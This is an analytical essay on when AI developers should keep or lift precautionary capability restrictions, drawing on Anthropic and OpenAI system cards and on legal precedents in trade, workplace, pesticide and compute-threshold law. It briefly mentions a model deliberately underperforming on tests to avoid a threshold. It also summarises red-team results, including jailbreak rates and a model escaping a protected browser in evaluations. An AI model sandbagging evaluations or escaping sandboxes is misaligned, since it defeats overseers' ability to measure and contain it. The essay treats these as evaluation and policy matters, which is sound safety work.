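Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the stricter protections, although it also fell between the reassuring and alarming levels on both virology tasks. Its gain in the planning trial was much smaller, and outside experts who questioned the model found no significant increase in harm. The classification was therefore a judgement about all the results together. It was also partly for practice, because Anthropic had decided before it finished testing to launch its next top model under ASL-3 and try out the protections before they became necessary.

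### OpenAI and the "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the agent as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while its predecessor, o3, averaged 1.5. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median expert. Seven outside specialists gave it about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, but found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

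OpenAI gave a further reason that doesn't depend on any single test. Its earlier models were already close to the High level, and it believed that several minor improvements could together bring a model to that level. This reasoning accounts for small steps better than a comparison with the previous release would. A staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards, but conceded that nobody could be sure it was dangerous.

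OpenAI applied the same precaution to GPT-5, in nearly the same words. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence of the ability but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had put the previous Codex model below High. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send high-risk requests to the older, less capable GPT-5.2, and the company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

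OpenAI classified Astra at the higher level, Critical, as a precaution. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before the August 7 announcement, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

The doubt lasted 25 days, until OpenAI could base the restriction on test results. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

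In February 2026, nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

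The difference probably comes more from the subject than from the companies. Testers can prove that a model can attack browsers by safely producing a working attack in a few days, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon. Precautionary classifications in biology are therefore likely to last much longer, and the rules for keeping them matter more.

### Which tests become unnecessary

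Once a developer has applied the stricter safeguards, it no longer needs to know exactly which side of the threshold the model is on before it can release it. It can postpone the slow, expensive studies that would settle the question. Several other kinds of test are still necessary:

- **Tests for the next threshold.** Anthropic still had to check whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4. An expert spent two days trying to get help with novel biological threats and found the model about as capable as an earlier one that was far from that threshold.
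- **Tests of the safeguards.** Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% have to be caught by other filters, which also need testing.
- **Tests for other dangers.** A precaution in biology does nothing about hacking. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent separately for that and found it comparable to o3.

The first kind is easy to neglect, because a developer that has just accepted a stricter classification may feel it has been cautious enough. It can also be hard to do convincingly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objects that the company ruled out the need for ASL-4 before it had publicly defined that standard. This is a fair criticism of the safeguards, which were still largely undefined. But a capability test needs only a definition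 of the capability that would require those safeguards, and the 2025 policy gave one for biology: substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

The developer will also need the postponed studies if it ever wants to lift the restriction on the grounds that the model is harmless. If it cancels them, it makes the restriction permanent without deciding to.

### The precautionary argument

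The case for keeping such a restriction has four steps:

1. The developer can't rule out that the model has a dangerous ability.
2. Wrongly permitting the model would cost more than wrongly restricting it.
3. The developer can reverse the restriction, and keeps it under review.
4. Therefore, the restriction may stand until better evidence arrives.

The first step seems to justify too much. If "cannot rule out" meant "cannot prove impossible", every model would need every safeguard forever, because a critic can always propose another prompt or tool to try.

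Anthropic's standard was less demanding than that. It had to show that a model was *unlikely* to reach the threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely available techniques. It considered that standard met for Sonnet 4 at ASL-3 and for Opus 4 at ASL-4. The objection is still partly right, because "unlikely" has no numerical definition. A developer that can't rule out an ability might put the chance that the model has it at 2% or at 90%, and these call for different responses. OpenAI gave no probability for Astra in its August 7 announcement either.

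The second step leaves out the people a model would have helped. A biologist may take longer to find a treatment because a filter blocked a legitimate question, and a hospital may be hacked because its security staff couldn't use the best tool. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

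How much weight this deserves depends on how broad the restriction is. Anthropic released Opus 4 but blocked a narrow range of answers, and organisations it had vetted could get exemptions from some of the filters. It later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. The second step is easy to defend for a restriction like that, but much harder for a ban on the whole model.

The third step assumes that people will reverse a restriction when they should. An official or manager who lifts one gets the blame if something goes wrong, while hardly anyone notices the benefits lost by leaving it in place. Reviews are also easy to neglect. OpenAI's precaution in biology began with one product in July 2025, and by February 2026 the company was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". That may be reasonable, since the later models were more capable and gave more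 reason for doubt. But a precaution applied to one model after another can become standard practice without anyone settling the original question.

A company can also be under pressure not to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, since higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A rule that presumes danger weakens the incentive because the company doesn't have to declare anything. But staff can still persuade themselves that they have ruled the danger out, and precaution is harder to sustain when the safeguards are costly.

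### Sunstein's critique

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known criticism of this style of argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He objects to the strong precautionary principle, which calls for action against any possible serious harm even if the evidence is weak and the action is expensive. Sunstein argues that this principle is paralysing because regulation, inaction and every compromise between them create risks, so the principle forbids them all.

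He argues that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They give more weight to dangers they can easily picture, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains they never received. They also tend to neglect how unlikely a frightening outcome is. A plague designed with an AI model is easier to picture than the deaths caused when a medicine arrives a year late because researchers couldn't use the same model.

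One reply from defenders of precaution is that many official versions of the principle are much weaker than the one Sunstein attacks. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version avoids the paralysis, but it doesn't tell a developer which measures to take.

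The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more definite rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Under this rule, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face a realistic prospect of an unacceptable outcome if they do. The filters on Opus 4 come fairly close to meeting these conditions because most users lose very little. Withholding a model that could speed up medical research doesn't meet them, because people care a great deal about what they would lose.

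Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the principle be consistent, meaning that a version strong enough to justify a precaution must not also condemn that precaution. If a developer withholds Larch because it can't rule out an attack, it has to apply the same standard to the chance that withholding Larch leaves someone undefended. If it can't rule that out either, the standard doesn't favor either choice, and the developer has to compare how likely and how bad the two outcomes are.

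Sunstein himself accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, as long as people also weigh the burdens of prevention. The two sides are therefore closer than the debate suggests. Both allow a precaution against a realistic catastrophe when the burden is small, and want more justification as it grows.

### A rule for keeping or lifting

A simple rule makes this comparison explicit. Let p be the chance that lifting the restriction would lead to a catastrophe within a given period, H the harm it would do, and B the benefit people forgo over the same period while the restriction is in force. The restriction stands as long as

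p × H > B.

Suppose an attack carried out with Larch would do $1 billion in harm, and keeping unvetted customers from using Larch for another year costs $5 million. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the expected harm is $10 million and the restriction should stay, but if the chance is 0.4%, the expected harm is only $4 million and the restriction should be lifted. The break-even chance is $5 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.5%.

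For a catastrophe to happen, Larch must have the ability and somebody must use it successfully, so the chance of an attack is lower than the chance that Larch has passed its threshold. Suppose the developer, after its inconclusive test, thinks there is an 80% chance that Larch has passed 16 hours, and a 1.25% chance that someone would carry out the attack within a year if it has. Then p is 0.8 × 1.25%, or 1%. If better evidence lowered the 80% to 32%, p would be 0.4%.

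The 1.25% is the weakest estimate here. If it were 0.5%, p would be 0.4% even with an 80% chance that Larch is dangerous, and no capability test could have revealed the lower figure. A developer that argues only about what its model can do does not address this figure.

The rule also assumes that the restriction prevents the whole harm. If attackers could get around it 40% of the time, it would prevent only 6 of the expected 10, which is still more than 5. At 60%, it would prevent only 4 and would no longer be worth keeping in that form, so the developer should look for a better safeguard before considering removing it.

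Many people would refuse to put a figure on mass death, and a developer could choose figures that give the answer it wants. But a developer that lifts a restriction has implicitly decided that the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, and writing the numbers down at least lets others challenge them. When the possible harm is the death of millions, H is so large that even a tiny p justifies a narrow filter, and the exact value of B hardly matters.

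### When a new test is worth its cost

The developer can use the same numbers to decide when to pay for another evaluation. Suppose a perfect test would reveal whether Larch has passed 16 hours. The developer would restrict the model if it had, at a cost of 5, and release it at no cost if it hadn't. The test is worth the expected cost of the best decision without it minus the expected cost with it.

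| Chance that Larch has passed the threshold | Chance of an attack if released | Best decision without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | Restrict | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.5% | Either | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 32% | 0.4% | Release | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.125% | Release | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A test is most valuable when the choice between restricting and deploying the model is close. When the developer is already fairly sure that the model is dangerous, a new test probably won't change the decision to restrict it. This is the main reason a precautionary restriction can stand without a fresh evaluation. If the developer thinks the model is 80% likely to be dangerous, it shouldn't pay more than $1 million for the test.

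Real tests are worth less than a perfect one because they make mistakes. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses a quarter of the models that have crossed the threshold. A reassuring result would lower the chance that Larch has crossed it from 80% to 50%, which is still above the break-even level of 40%. The developer would keep the restriction whatever the result, so the test is worthless for this decision. It would be useful only if it missed fewer than one in six of the models that have crossed the threshold. For the same reason, a test that can't measure models as strong as Larch has no value here, however little it costs.

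Delay also reduces a study's value. If the developer expects to sell Larch for another 12 months and a study takes nine, the result can affect only the last three, so a value of 1 falls to 0.25. Anthropic's laboratory trial had this problem. A slow study may still be worth running if its results also apply to later models, but the developer should then judge it as research for the whole model line.

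### The legal model in trade law

Governments have had a rule for provisional restrictions since 1995. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and diseases. A country that restricts imports for such reasons normally needs sufficient scientific evidence and a risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows a temporary exception. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the first-instance panels, identified four conditions, all of which a country must meet:

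1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

The first two are conditions for adopting a measure, and the last two for keeping it.

The dispute was about whether a successful test on one variety of a fruit should cover another, a question much like the one AI developers face with new versions of a model. Japan feared the codling moth, a fruit pest, and accepted imports only after tests had shown that a treatment killed it. It demanded separate tests for each variety, even for different kinds of apple, and the United States objected. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Japan hadn't reviewed this requirement within a reasonable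 time. The duty to do so had existed only since 1995, but the missing information would have been relatively easy to collect. A reasonable time depends on the case, including how difficult the information is to get.

Later cases clarified when evidence is insufficient. In *Japan – Apples* (2003), Japan had restricted American apples because of fire blight, a bacterial disease that scientists had studied for about two centuries. The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Uncertainty that remains after plenty of research doesn't make the evidence insufficient. In *EC – Biotech* (2006), a panel rejected six European countries' bans on genetically modified crops for a similar reason. The European Union's own scientific committees had already assessed those crops, which showed that there was enough evidence for an assessment.

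Evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient. In the dispute over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, a panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called the foundations of existing knowledge into question. The Appellate Body rejected this test in 2008 as too strict. It held that new findings need only cast doubt on whether the existing evidence still allowed a sufficiently objective assessment, though the mere possibility of more research was not enough. It couldn't complete its own analysis of the hormones, so it never decided whether the European ban met the conditions.

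These rulings suggest a better reading of "cannot rule out", under which a developer can invoke precaution when its evidence doesn't allow a proper assessment, for example because its tests can't measure the model. Some remaining doubt after good tests isn't enough, nor is the fact that someone could always run another test. This reading answers much of the objection that nothing can ever be ruled out.

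The SPS Agreement binds governments and doesn't apply to AI models, but its conditions are a useful check on the AI cases. Anthropic's restriction on Opus 4 met the first two, because the quick tests left the risk uncertain and the company relied on the results it had. When it activated the protections, Anthropic also promised to continue evaluating the model, which met the third. It set no date for a decision, so it may not have met the fourth. Its policy required leaders to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year, but that review covered whether the safeguards were suitable and well implemented, not whether the model needed them. OpenAI met all four conditions with Astra within a month.

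The WTO approach also has limits. Disputes take years, and Japan kept its rule on varieties in force throughout its case. When a company restricts its own AI model, there is no equivalent of a trading partner to complain on behalf of the customers who lose access.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's February 2000 communication on the precautionary principle lists six requirements for precautionary measures. They should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, avoid discrimination, be consistent with similar measures, and rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Authorities should also review them in light of new scientific data, and the measures should state who is responsible for producing the missing evidence.

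Proportionality rules out aiming for zero risk, which the Commission says rarely exists. Some AI developers would have trouble meeting the consistency requirement. If a company filters answers about biology in its newest model but not in an older one that performs about as well, it needs to explain at least one of those decisions better.

The Commission treats time differently from the WTO. A precautionary measure is provisional, but it has no fixed end date and can continue as long as the scientific information is incomplete or inconclusive and society considers the risk too high to accept. This fits the earlier conclusion that a restriction should have a review date but no expiry date. It also allows an authority to let a restriction stay in place by default, because information is nearly always incomplete in some respect. The Commission's main protection against that is to name somebody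 who must produce the missing evidence.

### How a restriction ends and who has to prove what

A developer can lift a precautionary restriction if new evidence indicates that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to turn off the ASL-3 measures for Opus 4 for this reason, but didn't specify how sure it would have to be. As models improve, such evidence becomes the least likely reason for a restriction on a leading model to end. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's February 2026 policy commits it to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

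Better safeguards can justify wider access even if the model is as dangerous as people feared. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and, in the same announcement, that its safeguards were good enough for release. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. A restriction can also end because the danger has shrunk, for instance after software companies have fixed the flaws a model could exploit, or because the benefits lost to the restriction have grown to exceed the expected harm.

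The burden of proof should usually fall on the developer, which has the model, the test results and the usage records, and profits from release. The Commission notes in its communication that European law already requires companies to demonstrate the safety of products that need approval before sale, such as medicines and pesticides. For other products, the Commission didn't want a general reversal of the burden, and left authorities to decide case by case.

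Requiring someone to show that a restriction is unnecessary is fair only if they could do so. If no existing test could convince the developer or regulator that a biology filter is unnecessary, inviting evidence is pointless. Whoever imposes a restriction should state in advance what test result would be enough to lift it. A regulator that imposes one should also have to respond to the developer's evidence by a fixed date and give reasons if it keeps the restriction.

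A company that restricts its own model both sets the standard and decides whether it has met that standard. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' policies don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. This arrangement is riskier when a company lifts a restriction than when it imposes one, because only lifting it brings in more revenue. An outside reviewer would therefore be most useful when a company is deciding whether to lift a restriction.

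When it imposes the restriction in September, Larch's developer could write down the conditions for lifting it. It would readmit unvetted customers if a test lowered the chance that Larch has passed 16 hours to under 40%, provided that the test misses fewer than one in six dangerous models. If the developer's estimate of the chance of an attack changed, the 40% threshold would change too, and an outside reviewer would have to check the new figure. Every three months, the developer would look for a test good enough to meet the condition and publish what it found. If it found none, the restriction would remain, but customers would know what the developer was waiting for.

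## Legal limits that have outlasted their evidence

Larch's developer has promised to review its restriction every three months. Many legal limits come with no such promise and stay in force for decades after the research behind them has gone out of date. An old limit can still be a good one, because someone may have checked the latest evidence and decided that the number is right, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether anyone has.

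In 1989, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a regulation limiting the concentrations of chemicals in the air that American workers breathe. According to a later OSHA notice (1993), the agency considered 428 substances and left the limits for 51 of them unchanged. The limits for another 168 substances also stayed the same, because the agency hadn't considered them. A factory manager who read the tables couldn't have told which of the unchanged limits OSHA had judged sound and which it had neglected.

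### American workplace limits

OSHA's limits allow employers to expose workers to a chemical up to the stated level. If researchers later find harm below that level, the outdated limit still allows exposures that can harm workers.

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards as its own (OSHA, 2019). The agency didn't have to hold hearings or invite comments, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). Most of the limits it adopted go back to a list that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional association, issued in 1968.

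After the two years, every change required a full rulemaking, and by 1989 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances. It then tried to catch up with a single rule, which gave 376 substances either a stricter limit or their first one. The rule left 51 other limits unchanged and raised one.

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, sued. Judge Fay, who wrote the court's 1992 opinion, noted that they objected both to OSHA's procedure and to its findings on numerous substances. OSHA had grouped very different industries into broad sectors and drawn general conclusions about whether each sector could comply. According to LSD.Law, a website of case summaries, the court required OSHA to show separately for each substance that the risk was significant and that industry had the technology and the money to meet the new limit.

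The court struck down the whole rule, including limits that nobody had contested. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the reasoning wasn't wrong but the outcome was extreme, and that the unchallenged limits should have stayed in effect. OSHA instead went back to enforcing the earlier limits in March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. To replace one of them, the agency needs strong evidence about that particular chemical, though it never had to produce such evidence for the earlier limits.

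Progress since then has been very slow. In a speech quoted by ISHN, a trade magazine, David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, complained that the agency had issued two chemical standards in 12 years, one of them only because of a court order. At that pace, new limits for 376 substances would take more than 2,200 years. Michaels said OSHA regulated about 500 chemicals, mostly based on science from the 1950s and 1960s.

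OSHA now calls many of its own limits "outdated and inadequate" on its website. According to EHS Today, it also publishes, alongside its own, the limits that the hygienists' association and a federal research institute recommend. Employers who exceed only those recommended limits face no citation, however. ISHN reports that David Michaels, then head of OSHA, described the comparison as "strictly informational". OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) asked the public for information on better approaches, but the agency has since changed only a few limits, including the one for silica dust in 2016.

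Many of these limits therefore now remain in force because the regulator can't replace them at a reasonable pace, even though it has reviewed them and judged them unsound. A duty to review an AI limit would achieve little if the reviewer faced the same obstacle.

### European pesticide approvals

Under European law, the first approval of a pesticide's active ingredient expires after at most 10 years, and each renewal after at most 15. The manufacturer must apply for renewal at least three years before the approval expires. If the decision is late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, the European Commission postpones the expiry date.

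The General Court's *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025) describes how this worked for boscalid, a fungicide.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2008 | The first approval began, for ten years |
| June 2015 | The manufacturer applied for renewal |
| June 2018 | The Commission extended the approval by a year |
| November 2018 | Slovakia and France published a draft assessment, after the original expiry date |
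| August 2019 | The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asked the manufacturer for more information on 122 points |
| 2019 to 2022 | The Commission granted four more extensions of a year each |
| May 2023 | The Commission granted a sixth extension, to April 2026 |

The sixth extension lengthened a ten-year approval to more than 17 years, although nobody had completed a new assessment. The fifth, in 2022, was part of a regulation that gave 50 substances the same extra year, with no explanation of why each needed exactly that long.

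Pollinis France, an environmental group, challenged the fifth extension. The Commission replied that several short extensions were better than one long one and that the law didn't limit their number. It also argued that an extension required no analysis of the substance, because that belonged to the renewal decision. The first argument has some merit, since a short extension lets officials check on progress early. But the court found that the Commission hadn't assessed the circumstances of boscalid when it set the extension's length.

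On November 19, 2025, the court ruled against the Commission in this case and two similar ones. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), a press release, summarises all three. Together, the judgments set these conditions for a lawful extension:

1. The Commission must decide on the circumstances of each substance, and can't extend approvals automatically or systematically.
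2. The extension must last as long as the remaining steps of the renewal require, and no longer.
3. The Commission must check whether the manufacturer caused or contributed to the delay.
4. The Commission must take earlier extensions into account. Together they can't keep a substance on the market for a period that "greatly exceeds" the initial approval.

The court didn't say how much is too much under the fourth condition. It included the condition because a reviewer who looked at each extension in isolation would treat the fifth like the first. Suppose the permission for Larch's model line runs out after six months and the developer gets five one-month extensions. Under the formula used earlier, each extension raises the chance that the line has crossed its threshold by only 4 to 10 percentage points, but together they raise it from 4% to 40%.

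The third condition was central to the General Court's *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), which concerned the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission had argued that requests for more data are a normal part of any renewal, so the manufacturer wasn't responsible for the time they took. The court held that a manufacturer can cause a delay even if it meets every deadline, for example by submitting poor data. Officials therefore have to examine what was missing and how much delay it caused.

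Without that check, a manufacturer can profit from submitting an incomplete application, because its product stays on sale while officials wait for the rest. PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), a letter from the campaign group that brought the third case, claims that this has happened with numerous substances that the EU eventually banned. The group's own case concerned the sixth extension of dimoxystrobin's approval, which the EU later refused to renew. The case shows that repeated extensions can keep a substance on the market that eventually fails its review, though it doesn't prove that the manufacturer caused any delay on purpose.

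The judgments annulled the Commission's refusals to reconsider its extensions, but they took no pesticide off the market. By then the EU had already renewed glyphosate until December 2033. The Commission had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law. PAN Europe's letter of May 2026 mentions no appeal, though that doesn't rule one out. According to the letter, the Commission now justifies its extensions case by case but still grants them for a large number of substances, including some whose approval periods have more than doubled. If PAN Europe is right, the duty to give reasons has so far changed how the Commission justifies extensions more than whether it grants them.

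### The proposal to drop renewal dates

Four weeks after the judgments, the Commission proposed approvals with no expiry date for many substances. It wanted to reduce the backlog and concentrate on the most important renewals. Industry had long complained of delay. БНТ's *Иска ли Европа да намали употребата на пестициди на своя територия?*, a Bulgarian television report, quotes a trade association's claim that approval takes 7 to 9 years in the EU and 2 to 3 in Canada.

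The proposal excludes substances that the EU already wants to replace with safer ones, and those whose assessment reveals uncertainties or data gaps, according to *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2025). The number of substances left is disputed. In *European Commission opens the door to greater pesticide use in agriculture* (De La Feld, 2025), a Commission official couldn't give a precise number but denied that it would be the majority. *Pesticide Action Network raises alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* (PAN Europe, 2026) counts 49 synthetic pesticides, including glyphosate.

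Herbert Dorfmann, who is steering the law through the European Parliament, defends the idea in Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026). He says unlimited approvals would still be conditional, because officials could re-examine or withdraw them whenever new evidence pointed to a risk. This is a reasonable answer if somebody is looking for that evidence. foodwatch (2025), another campaign group, objects that the Commission could select substances for review but would have no obligation or timetable to do so.

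Supporters of regular reviews cite the insecticide chlorpyrifos. According to UA.News' *EU may abolish regular pesticide reviews*, the EU authorised it in 2006, and in 2019 EFSA concluded that it couldn't determine any safe level of exposure. Countries then had three months to withdraw it. The review was late, since a first approval should last no more than ten years, but officials had to do it because the approval was going to expire. Under the proposal to abolish regular reviews, a regulator would first have to decide that the substance should be reviewed.

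In September 2026, national governments chose a middle course on how long pesticide approvals should last. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* reports that they would give approvals with no time limit only to low-risk substances. Other substances would get 15 years at first and 25 on renewal, with some exceptions. Infobae's *Los Veintisiete acuerdan endurecer los límites de pesticidas peligrosos en alimentos importados* (2026) adds that, in exchange for the longer periods, EFSA would periodically review the scientific literature and monitoring data. None of this is law yet, and Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027.

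The governments' version is better than the Commission's, although 25 years is a long time. A regular search of the literature takes much less work than a full reassessment, and it can reveal which substances need one. If an approval stays in place after such a search, someone has at least looked for reasons to end it.

### Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws apply to models above a certain amount of training compute, whatever the models can do. Developers count it in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common estimate for a language model is

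C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if no test has shown that the model is dangerous.

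A presumption holds until someone disproves it, and Article 52 gives the developer a way to try:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification.

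The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. A developer whose model was classified this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

The Commission may itself change the number unless Parliament or the national governments object. The Act requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep up with advances such as better algorithms or hardware, but sets no deadline.

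In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans and safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace it with better criteria and update those regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the threshold even though no one had found that the number was wrong.

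California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The threshold is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't avoid it by showing that its model is harmless. Beginning by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition, but only the Legislature can change it.

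### How a fixed number loses its meaning

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer will need only a third of the compute to reach the same capability after one year, and a ninth after two.

| Years since lawmakers set the threshold | Operations needed for the original capability | Operations that a new 10²⁵ model would have needed originally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
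| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

If Larch took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it falls under the EU's presumption but not California's definition. Two years later, a competitor could match it with 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. After about two years and one month, training a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations, enough to reach California's threshold, would take too few to reach the EU's.

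The threefold rate is an assumption, and efficiency gains differ between tasks. The table also leaves out improvements made after training. With one typical technique from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained above the European threshold.

To keep catching the same capability, regulators would have to divide the threshold by nine after two years. Whether they should also depends on how dangerous the models are. Experience might show that models near the original threshold were less dangerous than lawmakers feared, or better defences might make them less dangerous, and then the threshold should go up. If it stays the same, the level of capability it catches gradually changes, and somebody has to decide whether the new level is acceptable.

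### The case for and against fixed numbers

A fixed compute threshold is predictable because a developer can estimate its compute before training begins and budget for the legal duties, whereas it may not have capability results until the model exists. The amount of compute doesn't depend on how hard testers try, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming on tests. A small regulator can check a claim about compute against records of chips and running time, but it may lack the experts to judge a claim about a model's biological capabilities.

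Fixed numbers can also be hard to lobby away. The procedure that stops OSHA from tightening its limits quickly would also slow an administration that wanted to loosen them. A vaguely worded capability threshold is easier to weaken, because a company can dispute its meaning in every case. But this protection comes more from a limit's legal form than from the number. A president removed the federal compute threshold with one signature, while changing California's takes a vote of the Legislature.

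The main objection is that a small model trained specifically for hacking or biology could be dangerous well below the threshold. The American order tried to allow for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU relies on the Commission to notice such models and classify them individually.

As computing gets cheaper, fixed compute limits also wrongly cover more models that are unremarkable. A company might train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations at a time when anyone can download a better one. It would still have to notify the Commission and either meet the extra requirements or argue for an exemption. The EU's rebuttal procedure makes this error easier to correct than California's definition does.

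As with a wide safety buffer, a false alarm does much less harm if it leads to further checks than if it leads to a ban. The European and Californian thresholds mostly trigger duties to assess, report and manage risks, so a rough threshold is defensible as long as the authorities keep it up to date and also check models that fall below it.

### The duties that made a difference

| Limit | Who must review it | Deadline | Reasons for leaving it in place | Can outsiders challenge inaction in court? |
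|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace limits | OSHA can revise them, but has no regular review to complete | None | None required | Sometimes, one substance at a time |
| EU pesticide approvals today | National authorities, EFSA and the Commission | Expiry after 10 or 15 years, with extensions | Required for each extension | Environmental groups can challenge extensions |
| The EU's compute threshold | The Commission | "When necessary" | None required | Probably difficult |
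| California's compute threshold | The Department of Technology, which can only recommend | Every year from 2027 | The department must report to the Legislature | Probably difficult |

The pesticide system is the better of the two older cases, despite its delays. Renewal requires an application and an assessment, and the approval ends if the Commission does nothing. Officials could still postpone the expiry for years, but each time they had to issue a public regulation, which environmental groups could challenge. OSHA's limits stay in force without any renewal decision for opponents to challenge.

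The expiry date on boscalid's approval did little by itself, because the Commission extended it six times. The court required officials to give reasons specific to the individual substance and to take the earlier extensions into account. But better reasons don't supply the staff needed to do the assessments. In its letter, PAN Europe asks the Commission to press national governments to raise their fees and hire more staff. Without that, the delays will probably continue, though officials will explain them better.

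Courts helped in Europe and did damage in the United States, largely because they reviewed different kinds of decisions. European judges reviewed decisions to keep old approvals in force, whereas American judges reviewed a decision to replace old limits. The American judges demanded detailed proof for each new limit, while the old limits took effect again without any. A court that finds fault with a new AI threshold could avoid restoring the old one this way by striking down only the parts that someone has successfully challenged, or by leaving the new threshold in force until the regulator corrects it.

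Outsiders may find it hard to challenge an AI threshold in court. The groups in the pesticide cases relied on a special right under environmental law to request a review of decisions. An AI safety group probably couldn't use that right against an unchanged compute threshold, and there might be no decision to challenge anyway. If the Commission had to publish a yearly decision on the threshold, with reasons even when it changed nothing, there would at least be a decision to challenge.

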